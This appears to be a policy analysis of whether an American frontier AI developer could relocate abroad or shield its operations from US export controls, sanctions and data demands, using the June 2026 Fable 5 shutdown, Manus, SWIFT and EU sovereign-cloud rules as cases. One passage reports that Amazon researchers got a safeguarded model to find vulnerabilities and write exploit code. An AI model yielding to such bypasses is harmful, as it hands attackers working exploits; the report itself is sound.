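Redwood Research considers a more drastic move, one that would free a developer from the US government's leverage. Its argument has five steps:

1. To become independent, the developer would have to move its chips, staff, money and model weights. If it kept renting computers from American cloud companies, the government could still act through them.
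2. The executive branch can block most of this without a vote in Congress. It can stop chips with export controls, and stop payments and transfers of property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a statute of 1977.
3. A developer could not leave secretly. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know, and the company would need millions of chips, whereas smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time.
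4. A developer that left its American assets behind would lose its place at the frontier.
5. The government would want to stop the move, even if the developer was going to an allied country.

Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* reaches a similar conclusion from computing power and capital markets. In March 2026, Leicht put Anthropic's share of a single Amazon project at about a million Trainium2 chips, on a campus that would draw 2.2 gigawatts. The EU's public supercomputers had roughly 57,000 AI chips in total. A private project for a one-gigawatt French supercomputer was only a preliminary agreement, and the large public AI centres the EU planned would not open before 2028. Chip counts are a crude comparison because some chips are much faster than others, but no plausible adjustment would close a gap of about 17 to 1.

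Leicht also argued that a move would ruin Anthropic's plans to sell shares. The company wanted to list before OpenAI and would have had to start again on a smaller exchange. Anthropic has since raised $81.3 billion on the Nasdaq, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Companies that listed in London in 2024 raised less than £1 billion in total. A move can no longer disrupt Anthropic's first sale, but the company will probably need more capital, and American markets remain the easiest place to raise it.

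A company might settle for less than complete independence. For example, it might only want a foreign parent that could resist American orders for European users' logs. Redwood Research's argument does not rule out such a change, because it concerns a developer that wants to be safe from orders to stop supplying its model. In June 2026 the government showed how it could use such an order.

### The directive of June 2026

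On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, apparently telephoned the administration about this, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that the finding was minor, because every older or rival model the company tested could write the same code.

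At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a notice to one company that a named export now needs a licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the two models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Export law can cover these employees because it treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export". Chris McGuire, a former official, told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had generally exempted new technologies from this rule to avoid disrupting American business.

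The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, also lost access.

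On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a second letter that partly lifted the restriction on Mythos 5. It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised to give the government early access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

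HSF Kramer notes that during the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so it could collect users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can now sort users this way, it could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. The government might then find it easier to issue one, because American customers would keep their service.

The letter's legal basis was weak in several ways. It cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to put interim controls on new technologies essential to national security, and a regulation meant to keep goods from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. The department had also said, in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely was not an export. And a regulation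 about military intelligence in a few countries is a weak basis for requiring a licence for a user in Canada.

No court has ruled on these doubts. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. On 23 June one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion is a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so it could not just wait for Americans to regain access. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under both the 2018 Act and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case after the government withdrew the order, according to Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (7 July 2026). Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from ordinary judicial review of government agencies.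 A company can still argue that an order breaks the Constitution or clearly exceeds the statute, but those cases are harder to win.

The directive is good evidence that the executive can restrict a developer within hours, and that the developer will probably obey before a judge considers the order. It is weaker evidence that the government could keep a company in the country for years. Anthropic had a good commercial reason to negotiate over two products it hoped to get back within weeks. A company determined to leave would have much more reason to go to court.

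The letter would also have restricted a developer that had already moved its parent company, because American export rules generally treat a company incorporated abroad as a foreign person. If Heron, the invented developer, had moved its parent to Dublin before receiving the letter, its engineers in San Francisco would have needed a licence to give the parent access to the model.

### Chips and money

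Developers rent most of their chips, so they have few to ship abroad. A departing company would have more trouble keeping access to the American machines and replacing them over time. Leicht warns that the Trump administration could restrict a foreign company's use of American data centres. The legal objections to treating remote access as an export would apply too, but Amazon and Google would probably obey first, as Anthropic did.

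New chips are a more durable constraint, because most advanced chips contain American designs and their manufacturers need American equipment. In 2020 the Commerce Department used this dependence against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, by requiring a licence for chips made for it abroad with American technology. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's best chips, stopped supplying them that September. The government could do the same to a developer in Paris. The Commerce Department's headquarters test for chips does not currently restrict French companies, but the department could write a new one.

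Under IEEPA, the president can block transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. If Heron Inc. sold its business to a new Irish parent, the buyer's interest would bring the sale within the statute. The foreign threat would be less obvious if an American company chose to move to Ireland. However, judges rarely second-guess a president's emergency declaration, and officials could point to the danger of foreign governments controlling the model.

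In February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not allow the president to impose tariffs. Redwood Research thinks this would not help a departing developer, because tariffs are taxes, whereas the government would be prohibiting transactions. This is probably right, since IEEPA lists blocking and prohibiting transactions among the president's powers. Executives who deliberately violated either IEEPA or the export control statute could also face up to 20 years in prison. Still, no president appears to have used either law to stop an American company from moving its parent company to an allied country, and a court might hesitate to approve the first attempt.

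Tax law would make a move expensive even if nobody blocked it. The United States would keep taxing the group as American under the 80% rule unless it had substantial business in the new country. If Americans ended up with more than half of the new foreign parent, American shareholders who exchanged their shares for shares in it, including early investors and employees, would also generally owe tax on their gains at once, even though they had not sold.

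The Treasury can also tighten these rules quickly. In April 2016 it issued new ones while the drug maker Pfizer was planning a $160 billion merger that would have moved its parent company to Ireland. Pfizer abandoned the merger two days later.

### Whether the weights could leave

Model weights are files, so they are much easier to move than chips. Until the government sends a new letter or makes a new rule, a developer can generally send its weights to a data centre in Dublin, and companies that serve users from data centres abroad presumably do this already. Redwood Research writes that taking weights abroad would be illegal, but at present that would require such a letter or rule. The AI Diffusion Rule was the first to control the export of weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), it covered unpublished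 weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and treated 18 close allies better than other countries.

A copy of a model that has already left the United States is still subject to American export law. The June letter covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country as well as exports, so Anthropic could not have avoided the restrictions by giving a copy already in India to an Indian company. The US government would have trouble enforcing them against the Indian company, but could threaten to prosecute whoever at Anthropic made the transfer.

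A developer might try to use an exemption in IEEPA that bars the president from regulating the export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. The statute's examples include films, photographs and CD-ROMs. In 2020 two federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly on the basis of this exemption, because people used the app to share videos and other material.

A developer would argue that weights are information in a digital format. The government would reply that people use weights as they would a machine or a program, rather than being informed by them as they are by a film. The Treasury's sanctions rules on Iran, for example, deny the exemption to software subject to export controls. The exemption also excludes some material controlled under a 1979 export statute. Congress has since repealed most of that statute, so a court would have to decide whether controls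 under its replacement also count.

The government probably has the better case on unpublished weights. Even if the developer won, it would gain little. The exemption limits only IEEPA, so the government could use the Export Control Reform Act instead, as it did in June. The exemption also would not release any chips or bank transfers.

A developer could take its weights out of export control by publishing them, because the export rules do not apply to published technology and the AI Diffusion Rule did not cover open weights. Anyone could then run the model in Dublin or anywhere else. But that would include the developer's competitors, and criminals could run it without the safeguards.

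Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem with the US government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. Researchers published the methods, programmers copied them, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. The comparison fits open-weight models well but secret weights badly, because only a few companies hold secret weights and the government knows which ones to contact.

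### Employees and new companies

A government can stop a company's money from leaving the country much more easily than it can stop the company's researchers. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) exempts transactions that people ordinarily make when they travel. A foreign researcher at Anthropic can go home, and an American can move to any country that offers a visa. The State Department can revoke a citizen's passport on national security grounds. The Supreme Court upheld that power in 1981 in the case of a former CIA officer who exposed agents, but using it against engineers for taking jobs in London would be extraordinary.

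Departing researchers may use their general skills but not their employer's trade secrets. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. Export controls can also restrict what Americans do in a foreign job. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chipmaking in China, and some who worked for Chinese chip companies resigned. A similar rule for work in Britain or France seems very unlikely while they remain US allies.

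Redwood Research thinks employees' knowledge alone would not be enough to compete with companies still in the United States. That may be too pessimistic about their ability to build the next model. Old weights soon lose much of their value, and a team that knows how to train the next model would take the most useful asset with it. But the team would still need enough chips for the training.

Researchers who want to work outside the United States can avoid the legal problems of relocating an existing company by founding a new one abroad. A new company has no American parent company to transfer and no model weights to export, so US officials have no transaction to block. Three former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral in Paris in 2023, and the US government did not try to stop them. It might respond more harshly if a large team left one developer together than it does when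 individuals leave.

The founders would avoid the restrictions on leaving, but they would start with very few resources. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion, a huge sum for a European start-up. By comparison, Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round the following May, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The new company would still depend on chips whose sale the US government could restrict.

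Chinese developers offer some evidence of how far behind a company that left might be. In July 2026, British and American government testers gave Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model, a simulated attack on a company network that required 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. A developer with less access to American chips can produce a strong model, but one that is still clearly behind. A company that left might lose its lead and still stay in business. Some founders would accept that, but investors who had paid for a frontier developer probably would not.

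### How determined the government would be

Redwood Research compares a frontier developer's departure to the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin moving to Canada, and expects the president, Congress and the public to support blocking such a move. Both parties describe American leadership in AI as a matter of national security, and the government has already taken a 10% stake in Intel to keep chipmaking in the country.

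The US administration has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China, but Redwood Research argues that it has more reason to stop a frontier developer from leaving. American companies profit from the chip sales, whereas a developer that left would take future profits and tax revenue with it. The government can also stop the chip exports later, but it would struggle to bring back a company that had left.

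The administration's hostility to Anthropic makes its likely response harder to predict. Two days after the June shutdown, Hegseth boasted that his department had kicked the company out of its building "forever", as Fortune (2026) reported. An official who feels that way might be glad to see Anthropic leave the country. But the Commerce Department had just prevented foreigners from using the company's two best models, including Fable 5, so the government is unlikely to let a foreign company own them.

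Political will could also weaken. The government lifted its June restrictions after 18 days, once Anthropic had made concessions, and a later administration might be less hostile. A developer would need several years to build data centres abroad, so it could not know who would be in office when it was ready to leave.

### Spreading out among allies

Leicht proposes a slower alternative, in which American developers would put a sizeable minority of their computers and business in allied democracies while remaining American. Governments in Europe and Canada could attract them with public contracts, investment from pension funds, looser copyright rules for AI training and faster permits for data centres. Leicht thinks the allies would have to present this to Washington as investment in American companies, because the administration would punish anything that looked like poaching.

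Under this plan, host governments would gain some bargaining power, because they could shut down a developer's local data centre if the developer broke a contract to supply them with its latest model. Leicht compares host countries to oil exporters, some of which have had considerable influence with a single-digit share of world production. If allies together hosted a tenth of the world's capacity for running models, taking that capacity offline could raise prices everywhere.

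Redwood Research doubts that a developer could leave by moving its staff and data centres slowly, and predicts that even this would provoke a substantial backlash from the government. Anthropic has so far opened several offices in Asia and Australia without any publicly known objection from Washington, but these offices only add to its existing operations. The Biden administration made a rule, now abandoned, requiring companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, which suggests that officials would notice a larger shift.

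Spreading its computers across countries would have done little to help Anthropic keep Fable 5 running in June. Even if a fifth of them had been in Britain, the American company would still have had to obey the letter, and its executives could have gone to prison for deliberately letting the British machines keep serving foreigners. The British government could have threatened to turn the machines off, but that would have hurt Anthropic and its British customers before it hurt the Commerce Department. To keep the model running, Britain would have needed its own copy of the weights and people able to run it without Anthropic's help.

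Dispersal might be more useful before the government makes a decision, because American officials might hesitate to cut off a country that hosts machines their own companies need. Allies also have a strong reason to try it. After the June shutdown, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Leicht's plan is more realistic than relocation mainly because it has a more modest goal. It would give allies more influence over an American developer without making the developer independent of the United States.

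### Manus and the Chinese government

The Chinese government has shown how a home country can respond after a company has left. Manus, which makes AI agents, began in China and became famous in March 2025. It built its product on other companies' models, including Claude, so it did not have to move frontier model weights or a large stock of chips. That summer it moved its headquarters and core engineers to Singapore and dismissed most of its staff in China. By most tests of a legal home, it had become a Singaporean company.

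In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus for a reported $2 billion or more. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would end its operations in China. Within about ten days, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. In March 2026 it emerged that the authorities had called two of Manus's founders to a meeting in Beijing and then barred them from leaving China. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, which conducts security reviews of foreign investment, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it.

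Meta is American and Manus was Singaporean, so Chinese officials could not seize Manus. But they could put pressure on two founders who were within reach, and on Meta, which earned about $18 billion in 2024 from advertisers based in China. They could also argue that the engineers had developed the technology in China and that its transfer to Singapore had needed approval at the time. If a developer moves abroad and later seeks a buyer, its former government may therefore treat the move and the sale as a single transaction.

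The American government has a comparable power to review foreign purchases of businesses that operate in the United States, sometimes long after the deals close. In 2020 Trump ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell TikTok's American business because ByteDance had bought Musical.ly, a Shanghai-based app with many American users, in 2017. That order covered only the business in the United States, whereas China blocked the sale of all of Manus after it had moved its headquarters to Singapore.

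Manus should have been much easier to relocate than Anthropic because it was small, owned little hardware, and had moved its most important people before it attracted the government's attention. It still could not complete the sale freely, mainly because its founders went back to China. Chinese founders who stay abroad and have no close relatives or property in China would probably be harder to stop. An American executive has somewhat better protection because an American court would review a ban on leaving the country, but few executives would want to give up visiting home.

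### Threats to leave

Developers have sometimes suggested that they would leave if governments regulated them too heavily. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California safety bill, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, but he gave other reasons too, so it is hard to tell how much such warnings mattered.

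Redwood Research concludes that American developers cannot gain leverage by threatening to move abroad. This seems right for a threat to move the whole company, because officials know that they could probably block the move and that the developer would lose its lead by attempting it. Leicht adds that a public invitation from Europe gives Anthropic no leverage for the same reason, and that Anthropic might have to reject the offer loudly to prove its loyalty.

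Moving to another American state is a more credible threat. No export control stops a company from leaving California for Texas, and Tesla moved its headquarters there in 2021. But SB 1047 would have applied to developers doing business in California wherever they were based, and SB 53, which the state adopted, also does not mention a developer's headquarters. A developer could move its jobs and some of its tax payments to Texas, but it would not escape either bill's requirements unless it also gave up its Californian customers.

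A developer can more plausibly threaten to delay a model's release in one country or to build its next data centre in another. It could do either without moving its parent company, and governments that want investment have reason to listen. Neither threat gives it much protection against its home government in a dispute like Anthropic's. In June, Anthropic got its models back by offering concessions, including more US government access to its future models.

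## Corporate arrangements for separating the legal home from operations

A developer that cannot leave its home country can still try to put part of its business beyond its government's reach. It might run its European service through a separate subsidiary, license its model to a local company, or leave a copy of the model's weights with a custodian abroad. Cloud companies already sell similar arrangements as "sovereign". *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) warns that this may let private suppliers define sovereignty on their own terms. Buyers therefore need to judge an arrangement by something other than its label.

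### A test for real separation

Five questions help to show which governments still have power over an arrangement:

- Who appoints the directors? Anyone who can replace them can usually get an instruction obeyed.
- Who can log in? An engineer who can open files from another country can also copy them there.
- Who supplies the updates? A supplier can stop sending them, or hide code in them that copies data or turns the service off.
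- Who holds the encryption keys? Without them, the files are unreadable.
- Which individuals can a court punish? Orders work because particular people would face fines or prison for ignoring them.

The question about directors concerns the legal-right definition of control, and the question about log-ins concerns the practical-ability definition. An unfavorable answer to either can defeat the arrangement. For example, if Irish owners appoint every director of a company in Dublin but a contractor in Texas has an administrator's password, an American court may be able to order the contractor to use it.

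### SWIFT

SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative, owned by banks, that carries payment messages between them. In 2001 it kept a full copy of its recent messages at each of two operating centres, one in the Netherlands and one in Virginia. After the attacks of 11 September, the US Treasury served subpoenas on the Virginia centre to search the messages for terrorists' payments. SWIFT complied, but negotiated limits on the searches and the right to monitor them. The programme stayed secret until The New York Times disclosed it in 2006.

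SWIFT's staff in Virginia could retrieve messages between two European banks, and American courts could punish them for refusing to do so, even though no American company could appoint SWIFT's board or give it orders. Belgium's privacy commission concluded that SWIFT had broken Belgian law. SWIFT then opened a centre in Switzerland, and from January 2010 it kept messages sent within Europe out of the United States.

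The Treasury could have argued that SWIFT still controlled those messages wherever it kept them, but the United States negotiated with the EU instead. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010, and a revised treaty took effect that August. Under the treaty, Europol checks that each American request is necessary and as narrow as possible. SWIFT then sends the data in bulk, and the Treasury may search it only in connection with terrorism. Overseers, including an EU appointee, can block a search.

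Chavez cites the treaty as evidence that the US government can accept limits on its access to foreign data. The limits were weak at first. In 2011 Europol's supervisory body found that the requests were too vague to check properly, and that Europol had approved them anyway. Still, moving the data meant that the US government had to negotiate for access it had previously obtained by secret subpoena, and the European Parliament could veto the agreement.

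The move gave SWIFT no protection against American pressure to cut off its customers. In November 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran and warned that SWIFT could face sanctions too. SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks, although the EU opposed the American policy. SWIFT's member banks needed access to dollars, so American officials could pressure SWIFT wherever it stored its messages.

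### Marc Rich's sale of his American company

Marc Rich & Co. A.G., a commodities trader in Zug, Switzerland, had forty branch offices worldwide but none in the United States, where a New York subsidiary did its business. In 1982 a federal grand jury was investigating whether the group had shifted at least $20 million of the subsidiary's taxable income to the Swiss parent. The grand jury demanded the parent's records of oil trades. The parent replied that the court had no power over it and that Swiss law prohibited disclosure.

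The appeals court disagreed. *In the Matter of a Grand Jury Subpoena Directed to Marc Rich* (Van Graafeiland, 1983) states that the test for producing documents is "control, not location". The two companies had the same five directors, two of whom, Marc Rich and his partner Pincus Green, lived in the United States. If the group had evaded American tax, at least part of the crime had taken place in the country. The court upheld a fine of $50,000 for each day the parent refused.

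At the end of June 1983, just before the fines were due to start, the parent sold its American subsidiary to a company called Clarendon. Formally, the parent no longer had an American subsidiary whose assets the court could seize. But Clarendon was only weeks old, and the industry history Montana Aluminum (2024) calls it a front for Rich. The trial judge, Leonard Sand, treated the sale as a ploy to frustrate his order and kept the American company's assets available to pay the fines. Even a sale to a genuine buyer would not have ended his power over the parent, because that power came from the parent's alleged part in an American crime.

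The fines reached about $21 million. Rich and Green had gone to Switzerland, which refused to extradite them, so the court could take the group's American money but could not imprison the two men who ran it. A developer that wanted to separate its American business would need to sell it well before a dispute, to a buyer with its own money and directors. If it sold to its own managers in the week after a subpoena, a judge would probably react as Sand did.

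### Four current arrangements

The table applies the test to four arrangements, based mainly on what the companies have announced. The last column refers to the government each arrangement is meant to keep out, which is the Chinese government for TikTok and the US government for the others.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the directors | Who can log in | Who supplies updates | Who holds the keys | Whom the outside government can punish |
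|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon | Staff in the EU | Amazon | Customers can | Amazon's American executives |
| Bleu and S3NS | Mainly French companies | Their own staff | Microsoft or Google | The operator or its customers | Executives at Microsoft or Google |
| TikTok's US business | Mostly American investors | The venture and Oracle | The venture, using licensed technology | Not announced | ByteDance's staff in China |
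| Microsoft's code copy in Switzerland | Microsoft | Microsoft, until it releases the copy | Nobody, after a cut-off | Not announced | Microsoft's American executives |

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. EU residents operate it, and Amazon plans to eventually have only EU citizens do so. Amazon governs it separately from its other cloud regions and designed it to keep running if it is disconnected from the rest of the world. But Amazon owns the whole business, so an American court would probably find that Amazon controls the data unless technical measures block its access.

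A subsidiary's legal form can make some difference to how easily it can refuse instructions from an American parent. Amazon's German subsidiary is a GmbH, a private limited company whose shareholders can generally give the managing directors binding instructions, though not to break the law. An AG, the German form that many large companies use, could refuse more easily because its management board normally makes its own decisions. The parent could still elect new members to the supervisory board, which appoints the managers, but this would take longer and be harder to hide than giving an instruction.

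In June 2025, a Microsoft executive publicly acknowledged that such promises have limits. A French Senate inquiry into public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never give American authorities the French citizens' data that public bodies had entrusted to it without France's agreement. Carniaux answered that he could not guarantee this, but that it had never happened. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a similar admission by Microsoft's lawyers as evidence that the CLOUD Act is a practical problem for Europe.

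According to Chavez, Microsoft's transparency report for the second half of 2025 discloses that the company produced a European business customer's content. This is less reassuring than Carniaux's answer but does not contradict it, because the customer may not have been French or a public body.

Bleu and S3NS avoid the ownership problem. The French companies Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which sells Microsoft's cloud and office software from French data centres. S3NS, which the defence company Thales controls, does the same with Google's cloud technology. Both companies designed their services to meet SecNumCloud, a French security standard that limits non-European shareholders to 24% of a provider's shares each and 39% together.

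If American prosecutors ordered Microsoft to produce a Bleu customer's files, Microsoft could reply that its staff cannot log in and that it cannot instruct Bleu's directors. That would be a strong answer under both definitions of control. Updates are a bigger weakness, because Bleu and S3NS can inspect new software before installing it but depend on Microsoft and Google to write it. If the US government banned further supplies, the services could continue for a while, but they would accumulate security flaws that their operators would struggle to fix. Orange, Capgemini and Thales also do business in the United States, so American officials could pressure them directly.

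### TikTok's American joint venture

TikTok's joint venture is meant to keep out the Chinese government. A 2024 US statute required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to give up control of the app or stop operating it in the United States. The statute treats a stake of 20% or more as control. Under a deal that closed in January 2026, ByteDance kept 19.9% of the joint venture, a new American company. Oracle and Silver Lake, both American, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, hold 15% each. Most of the seven directors are American.

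ByteDance had earlier offered to put American users' data in a ring-fenced subsidiary, with Oracle checking the software. The US government refused, partly because it did not believe anyone could check the updates well enough. TikTok's source code had about two billion lines, and Oracle estimated that reviewing it would take three years. Model weights would be even harder to check.

The joint venture limits ByteDance's influence over the board and access to TikTok's American systems much better than the subsidiary would have. Oracle stores American users' data, and the venture retrains the recommendation algorithm on it. But ByteDance still licenses the algorithm to the venture and kept TikTok's American advertising and shopping businesses. The 2024 statute prohibits an "operational relationship" with ByteDance after the sale, including cooperation on the algorithm, so some members of Congress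 questioned whether the licence was legal.

The statute lets the president decide whether a sale meets its requirements, and Trump approved this one in September 2025. The sale also needed China's approval, because Chinese export controls cover recommendation algorithms. A developer that licensed its model to a foreign joint venture might likewise need the approval of two governments, and its home government could demand changes to the licence in exchange for approval.

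### Microsoft's copy of its code

The copy of its code that Microsoft promised to keep in Switzerland is for use only if the company has to stop serving Europe. Its value would depend on who could release it. If a Microsoft employee controlled the release, an American order could forbid it. An independent Swiss custodian with standing instructions would be harder to stop, but American export law could still apply to the code, as it did to Anthropic's models abroad under the June directive. European partners would also need machines to run the code and engineers who understood it.

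Model weights would be easier to use after a cut-off, because a partner with enough chips could run a model without understanding how the developer had trained it. But the developer would have to deposit each new model, and an order could stop further deposits just when the partner most needed them.

### The EU's four assurance levels

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission published on 3 June 2026, would give European public bodies a common standard for these arrangements. Nine days after its publication, the US government's directive led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5. According to William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, this coincidence did more for the sovereignty agenda than any policy announcement could have.

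Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) explains that nearly every cloud provider selling to the public sector would have to meet level 1. Authorities would assess which of their activities need a higher level. The detailed criteria are in the annexes to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

| Level | Who may control the provider | Main additional conditions | Who checks | Expected share of public-sector use |
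|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone, with one restriction | An EU company; machines and customer data in the EU | The provider, then usually a national authority | 70% |
| 2 | Anyone, with safeguards against foreign governments | Staff in the EU; a plan for replacing foreign software | An independent auditor and a national authority | 20% |
| 3 | Only EU owners, unless the Commission approves the foreign country | Staff with EU citizenship | The same | 9% |
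| 4 | Only EU owners | No foreign control over how the software develops | The same | 1% |

The first three percentages are Commission estimates reported in Digital Magazin's *Cloud*, and the last comes from Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*. Judging by these figures, American companies could keep competing for most public contracts. The level 1 restriction concerns countries that make companies report software vulnerabilities to the government before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021.

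An American-owned provider might find level 2 harder to reach than it first appears. It must show that it has prevented foreign governments from getting customers' data, disrupting the service or imposing their sanctions on it. For foreign-controlled providers, the annexes suggest that auditors look for proof that the company is unable to comply with a foreign demand "legally, technically and operationally". It is hard to see how a company owned by Amazon or Microsoft could prove that it is legally unable to comply, given the CLOUD Act. But according to Mondaq, companies with separate European structures could reach level 2 and possibly level 3. Much would depend on whether auditors accepted technical barriers as a substitute for legal ones.

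Bleu and S3NS could plausibly qualify for level 3. A note in the annexes says that joint ventures between European and foreign companies can qualify, apparently at this level. But auditors must also look for control through business relationships, such as a very long-term supply agreement that gives the supplier as much power as a shareholder. Bleu could not operate for long without Microsoft, so a strict auditor might decide that Microsoft controls it. Neither company seems able to reach level 4 while Microsoft and Google decide how the software develops.

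The criteria also cover European companies with subsidiaries abroad. Suppose Heron, the invented developer, had an Irish parent that sold cloud services to European governments, and an American subsidiary in San Francisco. From level 2 up, auditors would check that the subsidiary could not open customers' data and had no administrator accounts in the European systems. They would also check that it could not instruct European staff to disclose data, and that it passed any American government request to the Irish parent. If Heron met these conditions, it would have a good argument that its American subsidiary did not control the European logs, even under the practical-ability test.

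Providers at level 2 or above must also ensure that no data from the service is used to train any AI system that a foreign company operates. An American developer could therefore serve a European ministry at level 2 only if it didn't train on the ministry's chats.

Article 18 of the proposal would let the European Commission admit companies from an approved foreign country to level 3. The country must have no measures that could force a provider to disrupt its service or apply foreign sanctions, and it must give European cloud companies fair access to its market. The United States could not meet the first condition without changing its sanctions and export control laws. A promise to use those laws sparingly would probably not be enough under the current wording.

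The proposal is far from becoming law. The two members of the European Parliament in charge of it presented their draft report on 11 November 2026, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). A committee vote is due in mid-March 2027 and a full Parliament vote in April. National ministers took note of a progress report on 1 December, as TASR's *Ministerstvo* reported, and the target for adoption is late 2027.

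The draft report would make several important changes, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. Private companies in critical sectors such as energy and health would have to assess whether their most important activities need level 2, 3 or 4. A fixed list would assign tax records to level 3 and defence and intelligence work to level 4, but the national governments' draft excludes defence and national security. The report would let EU residents, as well as citizens, do some of the protected work. techUK, which represents British technology companies, doubts that Europe has enough suppliers of its own to meet the resulting demand.

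### What ownership rules leave out

Chavez argues that ownership rules have only a limited effect, and this proposal is his main example. He worries that Europe could spend years and billions of euros on it and still be exposed to American cut-offs and data demands. In his view, only the US government can limit those powers.

The proposal's treatment of chips supports the objection. Its criteria cover software but exclude hardware, so a level 4 cloud could run entirely on Nvidia chips. An export ban could prevent the cloud from growing or replacing broken machines, though chips that Europe already had would keep working. This would be a serious weakness for a frontier developer, which needs better chips every year or two.

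The higher levels should protect better against disclosure, because they also regulate log-ins, support staff and who can give instructions. An American order requiring Google to hand over an S3NS customer's files would face obstacles that an order for files in Google's own cloud would not. The rules also seem worthwhile for a tax authority that mainly fears secret disclosure, but they offer less to a hospital that mainly fears that an American model it relies on will stop working.

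### Data embassies

Two governments can agree to protect data that one stores in the other's territory. In 2017 Estonia, worried about cyberattacks and a possible Russian invasion, agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of important state databases in a data centre there. Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part of the centre without permission. People call this a data embassy, although the data centre is not part of a diplomatic mission and needed its own treaty.

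Estonia does well on the test's questions about log-ins and keys, and its own officials run the systems. But the protection limits Luxembourg's power over the data, not Estonia's. A developer trying to escape its home government would need protection from that government. A 2018 Bahraini decree allows foreign customers, including companies, to keep data in Bahrain under their own country's law, and it lets that country's courts order disclosure. If an American developer used such a scheme, its data in Bahrain would still be under American jurisdiction.

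A data embassy would be more useful to a government that wanted its own copy of a model. France could license the weights from a French developer and keep a copy in Luxembourg, where neither an invasion of France nor a Luxembourg court could easily affect it. The United States would have no direct power over the copy unless an American company supplied the machines or could log in to them.

### The archives of international organisations

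International organisations have broader protection. Under a 1946 convention, the United Nations' archives, and all documents "belonging to it or held by it", are inviolable wherever they are. The UN could argue that "held by it" covers a file it stores for someone else. The United States has joined the convention, so an American court should refuse to order the UN to produce such a file. A new organisation would need a similar treaty, and countries outside that treaty would not be bound by it.

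This protection applies to the organisation's copy but not to every other copy of the information. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court allowed a leaked American diplomatic cable as evidence, partly because it was already widely available. If a developer gave its weights to the UN but kept a copy in San Francisco, prosecutors could still demand that copy.

Legal immunity also cannot keep a service running. The International Criminal Court's archives are inviolable under its treaty, which the United States has not joined, but American sanctions still threatened the court's access to email. An organisation that ran a frontier model would need chips, electricity and updates from companies that must obey their own governments.

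### American assurances to the United Arab Emirates

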